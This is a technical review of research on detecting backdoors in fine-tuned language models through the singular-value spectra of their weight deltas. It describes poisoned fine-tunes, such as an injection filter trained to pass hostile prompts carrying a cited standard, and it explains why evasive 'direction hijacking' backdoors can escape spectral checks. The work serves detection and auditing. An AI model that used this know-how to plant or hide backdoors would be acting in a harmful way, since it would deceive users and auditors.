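# Spectral and low-rank signatures of backdoors in the weight changes of fine-tuned language models

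## What are weight deltas, backdoors and singular-value spectra?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, store what it has learned. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to write code in a house style or sort incoming email. Many developers publish their models' weights, and many of the people who fine-tune those models publish the results. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one model, Llama-2 7B, on the Hugging Face repository in July 2025.

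The weight delta, ΔW, is a weight matrix from the fine-tuned model minus the same matrix from the original model (the base model). Anyone who has both models can compute it for each matrix. ΔW contains the whole change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, but nobody can interpret it by reading it directly, because it often consists of millions of small positive and negative numbers.

A backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The model behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears, and then it does something its user never asked for, the payload. Researchers studying spectral signatures investigate whether backdoor training leaves a recognisable mark in ΔW. "Spectral" refers to the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. Researchers hope that a rule as narrow as "if the trigger appears,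 produce the payload" needs very few directions, so that a few singular values are much larger than the rest, but harmless fine-tuning may produce the same pattern.

### A backdoor, and an auditor who cannot see it

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a language model as a security filter that labels a prompt INJECTION if it tries to insert hostile instructions and BENIGN otherwise. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary training examples. Each poisoned example was a hostile prompt that began with a citation of a particular internet standard and was labeled BENIGN. The filter scored 95.7% on a normal test set, the same as a filter trained without the poisoned examples, so a developer checking its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But when Lelle put the citation in front of the 60 hostile prompts in that test set, the filter labeled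 all 60 BENIGN.

Some backdoors have a fixed trigger and a fixed output. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs "HACKED" whenever it meets the token "cf". Other backdoors have broader triggers or payloads. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained one model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, so its trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string. They trained another to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, a payload that no single word sums up.

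The auditor in this research has the weights of the base model and the suspect model, but not the trigger, the payload or the training data. The auditor could start by testing the suspect on many prompts, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a two-word trigger that splits into four tokens. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. A more efficient search would still need a starting point.

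Studies differ in what else they allow the defender to use or do. Khilar gives the auditor at least five ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, but forbids running the suspect model because it is untrusted software. Lelle lets the defender run the model on any test input. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues doesn't run the model, but it must first learn from a labelled collection of 400 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tunes for each base model. It's easy to overlook how much help this is when the detector is described as working "from weights alone".

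All of this work assumes that the base model is clean. A backdoor already in the base model is also in the fine-tuned model, so subtracting the base weights cancels it.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. It changes each weight matrix W in the base model to W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product is the change:

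ΔW = BA

The number r is the rank, and it is often only 8, 16 or 32, while the matrix itself has thousands of rows. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so a LoRA update with r = 16 can change the model's internal state in at most 16 directions at each matrix. Hu and colleagues start training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at zero. They also multiply the product by a constant, α/r, which can be folded into B. With r = 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, LoRA reduced the file stored for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

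That small file is a LoRA adapter, and people share hundreds of thousands of them. An auditor can get the weight delta directly from the adapter, without subtracting the base model. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the base by adding BA to W, subtracting the public base recovers BA, apart from rounding error.

The fine-tuning method affects how to interpret any spectral result. A LoRA delta has low rank by construction, whatever the training data contained, so its low rank is not evidence of anything about that data. The informative property is how evenly the update uses its r available directions.

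### Readers and writers

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, typically a few thousand numbers long. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it.

A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. If h is the residual stream on arrival, the layer computes

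h′ = h + O·a(h)

h″ = h′ + D·m(h′)

Here a(h) and m(h′) stand for everything the attention and MLP blocks compute before their final matrices, which are the attention output matrix O and the MLP's "down" matrix D. The layer adds to the residual stream only through O and D, which Petrowitsch and colleagues call writers. The other matrices are the readers, which take the residual stream as input. In a common design, the readers are the attention block's query, key and value matrices and the MLP's "gate" and "up" matrices.

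The trace of a trigger should be in the readers, because the model has to detect the trigger in its input, and the trace of a payload should be in the writers, because the model has to output it. A change confined to the readers can still alter the model's output, because it changes the hidden activity that passes through the unchanged writers. An auditor who inspected only the writers would then see a delta of zero.

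A fine-tune has many spectra, one for each weight matrix it changes, but a detector has to give one verdict on the whole model. The model in Lelle's experiment has 28 layers with seven matrices each, which gives 196 deltas, each with its own spectrum. Lelle takes averages and standard deviations over all 196. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues look at the four attention matrices of one late layer. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) splits the query and value updates of each layer into smaller blocks, one for each attention head (a unit of the attention block that works in parallel with others), and keeps a separate summary of every block. Averaging can hide a mark that appears in only a few matrices, and looking at a single layer can miss it. When two studies disagree about "the spectrum", one of the first things to check is which matrices each study used and how it combined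 them.

### The singular value decomposition

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which breaks it into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each piece consists of an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a gain σᵢ, the singular value. All the directions have length one, the vᵢ are at right angles to each other, and so are the uᵢ. Applied to an input x, the delta gives

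ΔW·x = Σ σᵢ (vᵢᵀx) uᵢ

Piece i takes the component of x along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the output. If a backdoor makes a group of hidden units in an MLP push the model towards its payload, Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the writer matrix to have a large σᵢ, with a vᵢ that picks out those units and a uᵢ that points towards the payload.

If a matrix writes to the residual stream, its output directions uᵢ lie in that stream; if it reads from the stream, its input directions vᵢ do. An auditor can compare directions in the stream with the model's activations or translate them into words. Zhong and Raghunathan use the leading uᵢ of the two matrices in each layer that write to the stream. The signs of uᵢ and vᵢ are arbitrary, since flipping both leaves their product unchanged, so an auditor has to consider both uᵢ and −uᵢ.

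The list σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … is the spectrum. A handful of statistics summarise it.

**Frobenius norm.** This is the overall size of the delta:

‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The Frobenius norm of ΔW is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it can be computed without any decomposition. Larger matrices tend to have larger norms because they have more entries. Lelle therefore divides the norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry.

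**Concentration.** This is the share of the largest singular value in the total:

C = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

It is 1 if the weight change lies in a single direction, and 1/r if the change is spread equally over r directions. The notation varies between papers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call this quantity energy concentration and write it as E, whereas Pitzalis and colleagues use E and "energy" for the sum of the squared singular values, which measures the size of the change.

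**Spectral entropy and effective rank.** Divide each singular value by the total, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), so that the shares sum to one. Then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and effective rank = exp(H)

Entropy is high when the shares are even and zero when one direction accounts for the whole total. The exponential of the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is the effective rank, which roughly counts the directions. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly r.

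**Stable rank.** This is also a count of directions, but it works with squares:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank squares the singular values, which makes small ones nearly vanish, so it can differ widely from the effective rank on a spectrum with a long tail. For a spectrum with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.3, the stable rank is 1.1, which suggests a single dominant direction, while the effective rank is about 55. Both are correct, so people may disagree about whether a delta is "low-rank" only because they computed different measures. This would matter most for full fine-tunes, whose deltas can have thousands of non-zero singular values.

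**Kurtosis of the entries.** The last statistic does not come from the spectrum at all. Let w run over the individual entries of ΔW, with mean w̄. Then

K = mean of (w − w̄)⁴ / (mean of (w − w̄)²)²

Kurtosis is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. It is 3 for the bell curve, and some authors subtract 3 so that the bell curve scores zero. Unlike the measures above, kurtosis can differ between matrices with the same singular values. For example, a 4-by-4 matrix with a single entry of 4 and zeros elsewhere has one singular value of 4 and three of 0, as does a 4-by-4 matrix with 1 everywhere in its left half and −1 everywhere in its right half. The first has a kurtosis of about 14 and the second exactly 1. Kurtosis can therefore be used to detect whether a change falls on a few particular input and output coordinates, which singular values cannot show. Pitzalis and colleagues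 also report a kurtosis, but they compute it over the singular values instead of the matrix entries.

### The shortcut for LoRA

Decomposing a large matrix is slow, and an auditor may have thousands of adapters to check. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, ΔW has nearly 17 million entries. With LoRA, the auditor doesn't need to form ΔW, because a little algebra reduces the problem to decomposing an r-by-r matrix.

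The tool is QR factorisation, which writes a tall matrix as the product of Q, whose columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and a small square matrix R. Factor B and the transpose of A in this way:

B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂

Substituting both into the update gives

ΔW = BA = Q₁R₁(Q₂R₂)ᵀ = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The core M = R₁R₂ᵀ is an r × r matrix. Because Q₁ and Q₂ have orthonormal columns, M and ΔW = Q₁MQ₂ᵀ have the same non-zero singular values. If M = UΣVᵀ, then ΔW = (Q₁U)Σ(Q₂V)ᵀ, so the columns of Q₁U and Q₂V are the singular directions of the full update. For r = 16, the auditor decomposes a 16 × 16 matrix instead of the full ΔW.

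Both Puertolas Merenciano et al. and Pitzalis et al. use this reduction, which is exact. It does not help with the kurtosis of the entries, so Puertolas Merenciano et al. rebuild ΔW in full to compute that. It also does not apply to full fine-tunes, which have no B and A to factor. For those, an auditor can compute only the first few singular values. These are enough for the stable rank, because the Frobenius norm can be computed directly from the entries, but not for the entropy, which depends on all the singular values.

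### Concentration and size are different hypotheses

Three invented spectra make the point.

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Spectral entropy | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.48 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 5.2, 1, 1, 1 | 5.48 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 4.12, 3.09, 2.06, 1.03 | 5.64 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Changing the singular values from 4, 3, 2, 1 to 5.2, 1, 1, 1 leaves the norm of the update almost unchanged but concentrates the update in one direction. An auditor who measured only norms would miss this change. Multiplying 4, 3, 2, 1 by 1.03 raises the norm by 3% but leaves every measure of concentration, and the kurtosis, unchanged because the factor cancels in each ratio. Even a change this small is relevant, since Lelle found differences of roughly 2 to 3% between the average MLP norms of poisoned and clean adapters.

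So "backdoors leave a dominant direction" and "backdoors leave a larger update" are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The largest singular value alone cannot show which is true, because it grows in both altered spectra, from 4 to 5.2 in one and from 4 to 4.12 in the other.

The two kinds of measure also vary for different reasons unrelated to backdoors. Size depends on the training setup. Khilar notes that a model fine-tuned at a lower learning rate (the step size of training) has smaller deltas throughout, and the constant α/r scales a LoRA update directly. Concentration is unaffected by a constant factor but depends on the rank. A perfectly even spectrum has a concentration of 0.125 at rank 8 and 0.031 at rank 32, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

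### How to score a backdoor and a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. It is paired with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts the model still gets right, because a backdoor that ruins the model's normal work is easy to notice. The attack success rate needs a baseline because an unpoisoned model can produce the same output by mistake, as Lelle's unpoisoned filter did on one hostile prompt in 60 (1.7%). Poisoned training data can also produce only a weak backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples instead of 25, the filters' attack success rate averaged 31%. A detector's score therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts such models as poisoned.

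A detector gives each model a score and flags the model if its score crosses a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags, and the true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned models that it flags. Some work counts prompts instead of models. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan monitor a model in use, so their false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that their monitor flags, which is not comparable to a rate over models.

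The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means poisoned models reliably score lower. So when Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues test single statistics, they report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC. This is reasonable, but it means a useless statistic will usually score a little above 0.5 by chance.

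The reliability of an AUC depends on the collection of adapters used to compute it. One of Lelle's collections has 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. With only four clean adapters, the measured false positive rate cannot fall between zero and 25%, and the rates that matter in practice are far lower than 25%. If a repository holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, a detector that catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1% also flags 999 clean adapters, so about ten in eleven of the adapters it flags are clean.

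The choice of comparison models matters at least as much as the detection scores. If the poisoned models were trained on different prompts than the clean ones, a detector can separate them perfectly by picking up that difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues address this by training a matched control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a statistic is as high for the control as for the backdoored model, it reflects the fine-tuning or the trigger phrase, not the backdoor.

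## Why might a backdoor leave a dominant direction in the weights?

Each token in the training data adds a rank-one matrix to the update of a weight matrix. If many poisoned examples add nearly the same matrix, their contributions should add up along a single direction, while those of ordinary examples spread across many.

### Updates as sums of outer products

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the vector it reads for one token. The loss measures how wrong the model's prediction was. Working backwards from the loss, training computes an error signal δ for this layer, which lists how much the loss would change with each entry of y. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then

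δxᵀ

This is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ, and it has rank one. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient at every step, so at the end of training

ΔW = −η Σ δₜxₜᵀ

with one term for every token in every step. LoRA trains B and A instead of W, but the same ingredients appear: up to a constant, the gradient is δ(Ax)ᵀ for B and (Bᵀδ)xᵀ for A.

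When n poisoned examples have the same trigger and payload, their inputs share a component a from the trigger, and their error signals share a component b from the payload. Their terms add up to roughly n·baᵀ, a single direction whose strength is proportional to n. The rest of each example varies, so it partly cancels or spreads over other directions.

The effect could be large in Lelle's training set, which has 25 poisoned and 546 ordinary examples. If each example contributed one term of strength 1 and the 25 poisoned terms were identical, the poisoned terms would add up to one singular value of 25. If the 546 ordinary terms were all at right angles to each other, they would give 546 singular values of 1. The poisoned examples are 4% of the data, but they would produce a singular value 25 times as large as any other.

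Real training falls well short of this because the error signal shrinks as the model learns. At the model's final matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary, δ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Once the model predicts the payload with near certainty, δ is close to zero and the direction stops growing. A rule that the model learns quickly may therefore leave a weaker direction than one would expect from the number of poisoned examples.

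Ordinary terms aren't at right angles to each other either. *GradSentry* (2026), which describes a filter for poisoned training examples, finds that 16 singular values capture nearly all of the energy in the gradients of this final matrix, both for single examples and for averages over many.

### When does a spike rise above the noise?

Even if the poisoned examples do add up to one direction, the rest of the update could hide it. Random matrix theory gives an exact answer for an idealised case. Let X be a large n-by-n matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/n, and add one direction of strength θ, usually called a spike:

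M = X + θuvᵀ

Without the spike, the singular values of X fill the range from 0 to 2, and the largest settles at 2 as the matrix grows. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens when the spike is present:

largest singular value of M → θ + 1/θ if θ > 1, and 2 otherwise

They also calculated how closely the leading singular vector of M matches the true direction u. The squared overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, tends to 1 − 1/θ² above the threshold and to 0 below it.

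| Spike strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

A spike of strength 1 or less doesn't move the largest singular value, and the corresponding singular vector carries no information about u. Just above this threshold, the spike produces an outlying singular value, but its singular vector has little overlap with u. The numbers are different for a rectangular matrix. If the matrix is four times as wide as it is tall and its entries have variance one over the width, the noise singular values end at 1.5 and the threshold is about 0.71.

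A visible spike can be tiny compared with the whole update. For n = 4,096, the Frobenius norm of the noise is about 64, and adding a spike of strength 2 raises it only to 64.03.

The threshold depends on the noise. If the noise matrix X were a random rotation, all its singular values would be 1, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that any spike, however weak, would produce an outlier. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of spikes whose directions are independent of the noise. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025) shows that when the number of signal directions grows with the size of the matrix, the signal reshapes the bulk of the spectrum and changes the threshold. Real weight deltas break these assumptions. The same training examples produce both the "noise" and any spike, and the entries of the noise depend on each other.

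*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) applied the theory to real fine-tunes anyway, to repair abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. It treated the delta of a full fine-tune as a few task directions plus independent noise, estimated the noise level from the median singular value, and deleted every component below a cut-off. In the units above, the cut-off for a square matrix is 2.31, so a spike survives only if its strength is above about 1.73. Across 14 clean fine-tunes of two small language models, the repaired models kept 97% of their score on the fine-tuning task and recovered 81% of what they had lost on the damaged benchmarks. The noise model is therefore useful in practice, but the result complicates backdoor detection, because the components above the cut-off in these models carried the ordinary task.

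Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tested the theorem on clean LoRA adapters, treating the pretrained matrix W as the noise. They calculated how strong each update had to be to add a new leading direction to W + BA. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers was equally accurate, but finding that median requires the measurements the theory is meant to replace. The new directions appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Xie and Alanwar attributed this to the theorem's assumption that updates point in random directions relative to W, which trained adapters violate.

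Neither test applies to a LoRA delta BA on its own. BA has at most r non-zero singular values, so it has no noise bulk for a spike to rise above. A backdoor direction in an adapter has to stand out from a few task directions instead, and the theorem gives no threshold for that.

### The original spectral signatures were in activations

The term "spectral signature" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poisoned images in a training set. They trained a network on the suspect data and recorded its internal activations for every image with a given label. They then subtracted the average activation and computed the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. They treated images with a large component along that vector as suspicious, removed them, and retrained the network.

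The method works because poisoned images shift the average. If a fraction ε of the images with one label are poisoned, and d is the difference between the average activations of poisoned and clean images, then the covariance of the mixture contains the term

ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ

This is again a rank-one spike. Tran and colleagues proved that the top direction separates the two groups if the squared length of d is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group in any direction. If 5% of the images are poisoned (ε = 0.05), this condition requires the averages to be at least about 11σ apart.

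Adding planes labelled as birds to the bird images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, raised the largest singular value of the activations from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. In one run with 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 83% of triggered test images. The filter missed 24 of the 250, but after retraining that success rate fell to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for a network trained without poisoned data.

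The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing. Tran and colleagues explain this by arguing that the network learns to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their explanation supports one premise of the outer-product argument, in which the x in δxᵀ is an activation. If a network amplifies the trigger, poisoned examples will share a large component of x, at least in later layers.

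It is still only indirect evidence about weights. The matrix that Tran and colleagues decomposed has one row per training image, and an auditor of a published fine-tune has no training data. Some attacks also don't produce a clear signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the method on an attack whose poisoned images show no trigger and carry plausible labels. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The method was set to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of image categories it caught none of the poisoned ones. The activations of poisoned and clean images were barely separated.

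### Strength and alignment when LoRA fails to remove a backdoor

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied the reverse situation, in which the base model already has a backdoor and the user fine-tunes it on clean data. LoRA usually leaves such a backdoor in place. In a RoBERTa film-review classifier with a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 99.7% after LoRA and 13.8% after full fine-tuning. On a grammar task, however, the backdoor also survived full fine-tuning almost intact.

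The common explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity. Luong and Chen instead blame the update's strength and direction. For a linear classifier, they proved that a clean update overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained matrix and of the update. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label. ρ_eff measures how much the update favours the correct label, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. If the two ρ values are equal and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, the update must be scaled up by a factor of 20.

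In BERT and RoBERTa models, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer, and the update's leading direction had a low but non-zero similarity to the leading pretrained directions. Scaling up a finished LoRA update removed the backdoor quite suddenly, but very large factors damaged clean accuracy. Luong and Chen's modified training method, which strengthens the update and penalises overlap with the pretrained directions, cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 6.5%. The overlap penalty alone cut it to 13.4%, but only to 93.8% when the trigger was a whole sentence, so direction is not the whole explanation. Luong and Chen measured overlap with pretrained directions in general, and they infer that these include the directions of the trigger.

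The backdoor here was in the base model, where subtraction would cancel it, and the deltas came from clean training, so these results don't measure the mark that a backdoor leaves in ΔW. The value s* also doesn't give a minimum size for a delta that implants a backdoor, because an attacker doesn't have to overpower an existing backdoor. For an auditor, the useful finding is that the same gain can have very different effects in different directions.

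### Reasons for doubt

The sum of outer products describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune with Adam or one of its variants. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so on the first step only the signs are left. For example, a gradient with rows (10, 1) and (1, −1) has singular values of 10.1 and 1.1, a concentration of 0.90. Its matrix of signs has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and two singular values of 1.41, a concentration of 0.50. A gradient of exactly rank one would stay rank one, because the signs of an outer product form another outer product, but a training batch mixes poisoned and ordinary examples, so its gradient is generally not rank one. It is unclear how much this matters after thousands of steps, since a direction that recurs in every step still accumulates.

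A backdoor can also be spread across several matrices. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for a deep linear network, a simplified model in which the layers are matrices multiplied together. Every layer receives the same error, transformed by the other layers, so every layer changes a little. Suppose a payload requires a total push of strength 8 and ten layers each supply a tenth of it. In the units of the spike theorem, each matrix then has a spike of 0.8, which is invisible, whereas a single matrix with the full push would have a singular value of 8.1. An auditor could try to combine the layers, but only if the direction is recognisably the same in each.

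The assumption that poisoned examples share a trigger and payload fits "cf" and "HACKED" much better than other backdoors. In the whale model of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the poisoned prompts share only a topic, and the answers mention whales in different sentences. The researchers also list references to events after the model's training cutoff as a possible trigger. Such examples may still share a direction in later layers, where the model represents topics, but early layers receive different tokens each time. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the answers also differ from prompt to prompt.

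Perhaps the most serious problem is that a clean task can also be a simple mapping. Lelle's filter only answers INJECTION or BENIGN. Suppose each label were a single token and the model put all its probability on those two tokens. For every example, the error signal at the final matrix would then have two non-zero entries, equal and opposite. All the outer products would share one output direction, so their sum would have rank one with or without poison. The signal gains some variety as it passes back through later layers to earlier matrices, but the 546 ordinary terms would still be far from the 546 unrelated directions imagined above.

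Clean updates can be simple even without such a special task. Balzano and colleagues show clean training runs of several kinds of network, mostly image classifiers, in which only a small part of the spectrum changes much, though they note that the theory behind this covers almost only linear networks. In the mathematical model of *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), a network that learns an uncorrupted target also develops a bulk with spikes. Its largest eigenvalue averaged 63.3, whereas the eigenvalues of the initial noise ended at 4. Calling a dominant direction suspicious therefore requires measurements of clean language-model fine-tunes.

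The most direct evidence against the argument comes from models that take both images and text. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, implanted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B by fine-tuning the small module that passes image features to the language model. They compared the deltas from six attacks with the delta from clean training and found almost identical singular values. Most of the top five input directions lay within 30° of the clean ones, but one was always more than 70° away. Removing the deviating directions from the delta brought the attack success rate to zero, so the backdoor depended on them. Keeping only those directions restored little of the attack, so they were not enough on their own.

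Yang and colleagues use the term direction hijacking for a backdoor that takes over a direction clean training would have used for the task, leaving the shape of the spectrum unchanged. The hijacked direction need not be the strongest one. Several attacks survived when the researchers searched only the top three directions, and they had to search the top ten to remove every attack they tested. Their triggers were visual, so text triggers may behave differently. But if hijacking also happens in language models, an auditor would have to compare the directions with those of a clean fine-tune, because the backdoor would not be detectable from the singular values alone.

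## What does ordinary fine-tuning leave in the spectrum?

Clean fine-tuning also leaves dominant directions in ΔW. Their strength depends on the base model, the training method, the data and the training settings.

### Early evidence that clean updates are simple

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers a model has to adjust to learn a task. Instead of training all the weights θ, they trained a short vector z with d entries, and a fixed random map P spread it over the whole model:

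θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed only 207 numbers to recognise paraphrases and 774 to recognise duplicate questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. The 90% standard is fairly lenient, since 76.5% accuracy is enough if full fine-tuning reaches 85%.

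The intrinsic dimension d is not the rank of ΔW. Each entry of z adds a multiple of a fixed random matrix to every weight matrix, and a random matrix normally has full rank, so ΔW would normally have full rank even if d = 1. A low intrinsic dimension shows that a task is easy to add to a pretrained model, but it doesn't predict the shape of the spectrum.

The result encouraged Hu and colleagues to try updates that actually have low rank. They adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices at several ranks. On WikiSQL, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.3% and 91.4% at the same ranks. When they adapted only the query matrices, however, WikiSQL accuracy rose from 68.8% at rank 1 to 70.5% at rank 4. They didn't expect a small rank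 to work for every task, for example if the task was in a language the model had not seen.

Hu and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64. Only the top input directions overlapped substantially, which suggested to them that these were the useful ones and that the others might be mostly training noise. The tasks were harmless, although an auditor might expect this pattern from a backdoor.

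The harmless updates also strengthened directions that the pretrained model barely used. One query matrix had a Frobenius norm of 61.95, and its rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91. The pretrained matrix had a norm of only 0.32 when restricted to the update's four input and output directions, so the update was about 22 times as strong there as the original weights. The norm was 0.02 for four random directions, so the update's directions weren't entirely new to the model. A rank-64 update was only about 1.9 times as strong as the original weights in its directions.

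### The fine-tuned matrix and the delta have different spectra

Many papers about the spectrum of fine-tuned models analyse W + ΔW, and their results don't carry over to ΔW. This is because, by Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W + ΔW can differ from the corresponding singular value of W by more than σ₁, the largest singular value of ΔW. If the largest singular value of W is 50 and ΔW has a single nonzero singular value, 2, then ΔW is as concentrated as a matrix can be, but adding it changes no singular value of W by more than 2.

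Singular values also change little when real models are trained. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared the singular values of each matrix before and after each training stage in 12 pipelines, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The cosine similarity between the two lists of values was always above 0.9999. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling and depends mainly on the largest values, so this test would miss some changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also reports nearly unchanged singular values after reinforcement learning.

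Training can change a model substantially even when these values stay stable. Qi and colleagues deleted the part of ΔW that only rescales W along its existing singular directions. They tested 25 training stages that had improved a model's mathematics scores. After the deletion, the models from 24 of these stages stayed within 4.3 points of their scores with the full ΔW. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a far larger one, lost 20.3 points.

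You can't tell from the singular values of a fine-tuned matrix whether the model still works. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added random matrices to the base model Qwen3-0.6B, each as large as the real update that turns it into an assistant. The random update changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.5%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13%, and accuracy rose to 64.5%.

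### Intruder dimensions

The singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix are more informative than its singular values. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared each leading singular vector of W + ΔW with all the singular vectors of W. They called a vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the pretrained vectors xᵢ:

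maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

The threshold ε is a choice, and a range of values was tried. In a large space, a vector can easily be unlike every member of a complete set of directions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, it can have a cosine similarity of just 0.016 with every one of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues searched the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix for intruder dimensions, the new leading directions that Xie and Alanwar tried to predict with the spike theorem. LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA on code or mathematics had them at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks consistently had them at ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never did, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, and neither did a LoRA model of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics. When the researchers looked beyond the top ten vectors, however, they found about as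 many intruder dimensions after full fine-tuning on code as after LoRA.

All of this training was clean, so an intruder dimension is evidence of LoRA rather than of a backdoor. The number of intruder dimensions rose with the learning rate and, at rank 8, with the size of the training set. The random seed made almost no difference.

A prominent direction may also matter less to the task than its size suggests. In a RoBERTa model trained with rank 8 to recognise duplicate questions, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 70% of its strength. Task accuracy didn't change, but the damage from fine-tuning to the model's general language ability shrank by a third.

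### The delta of a clean full fine-tune

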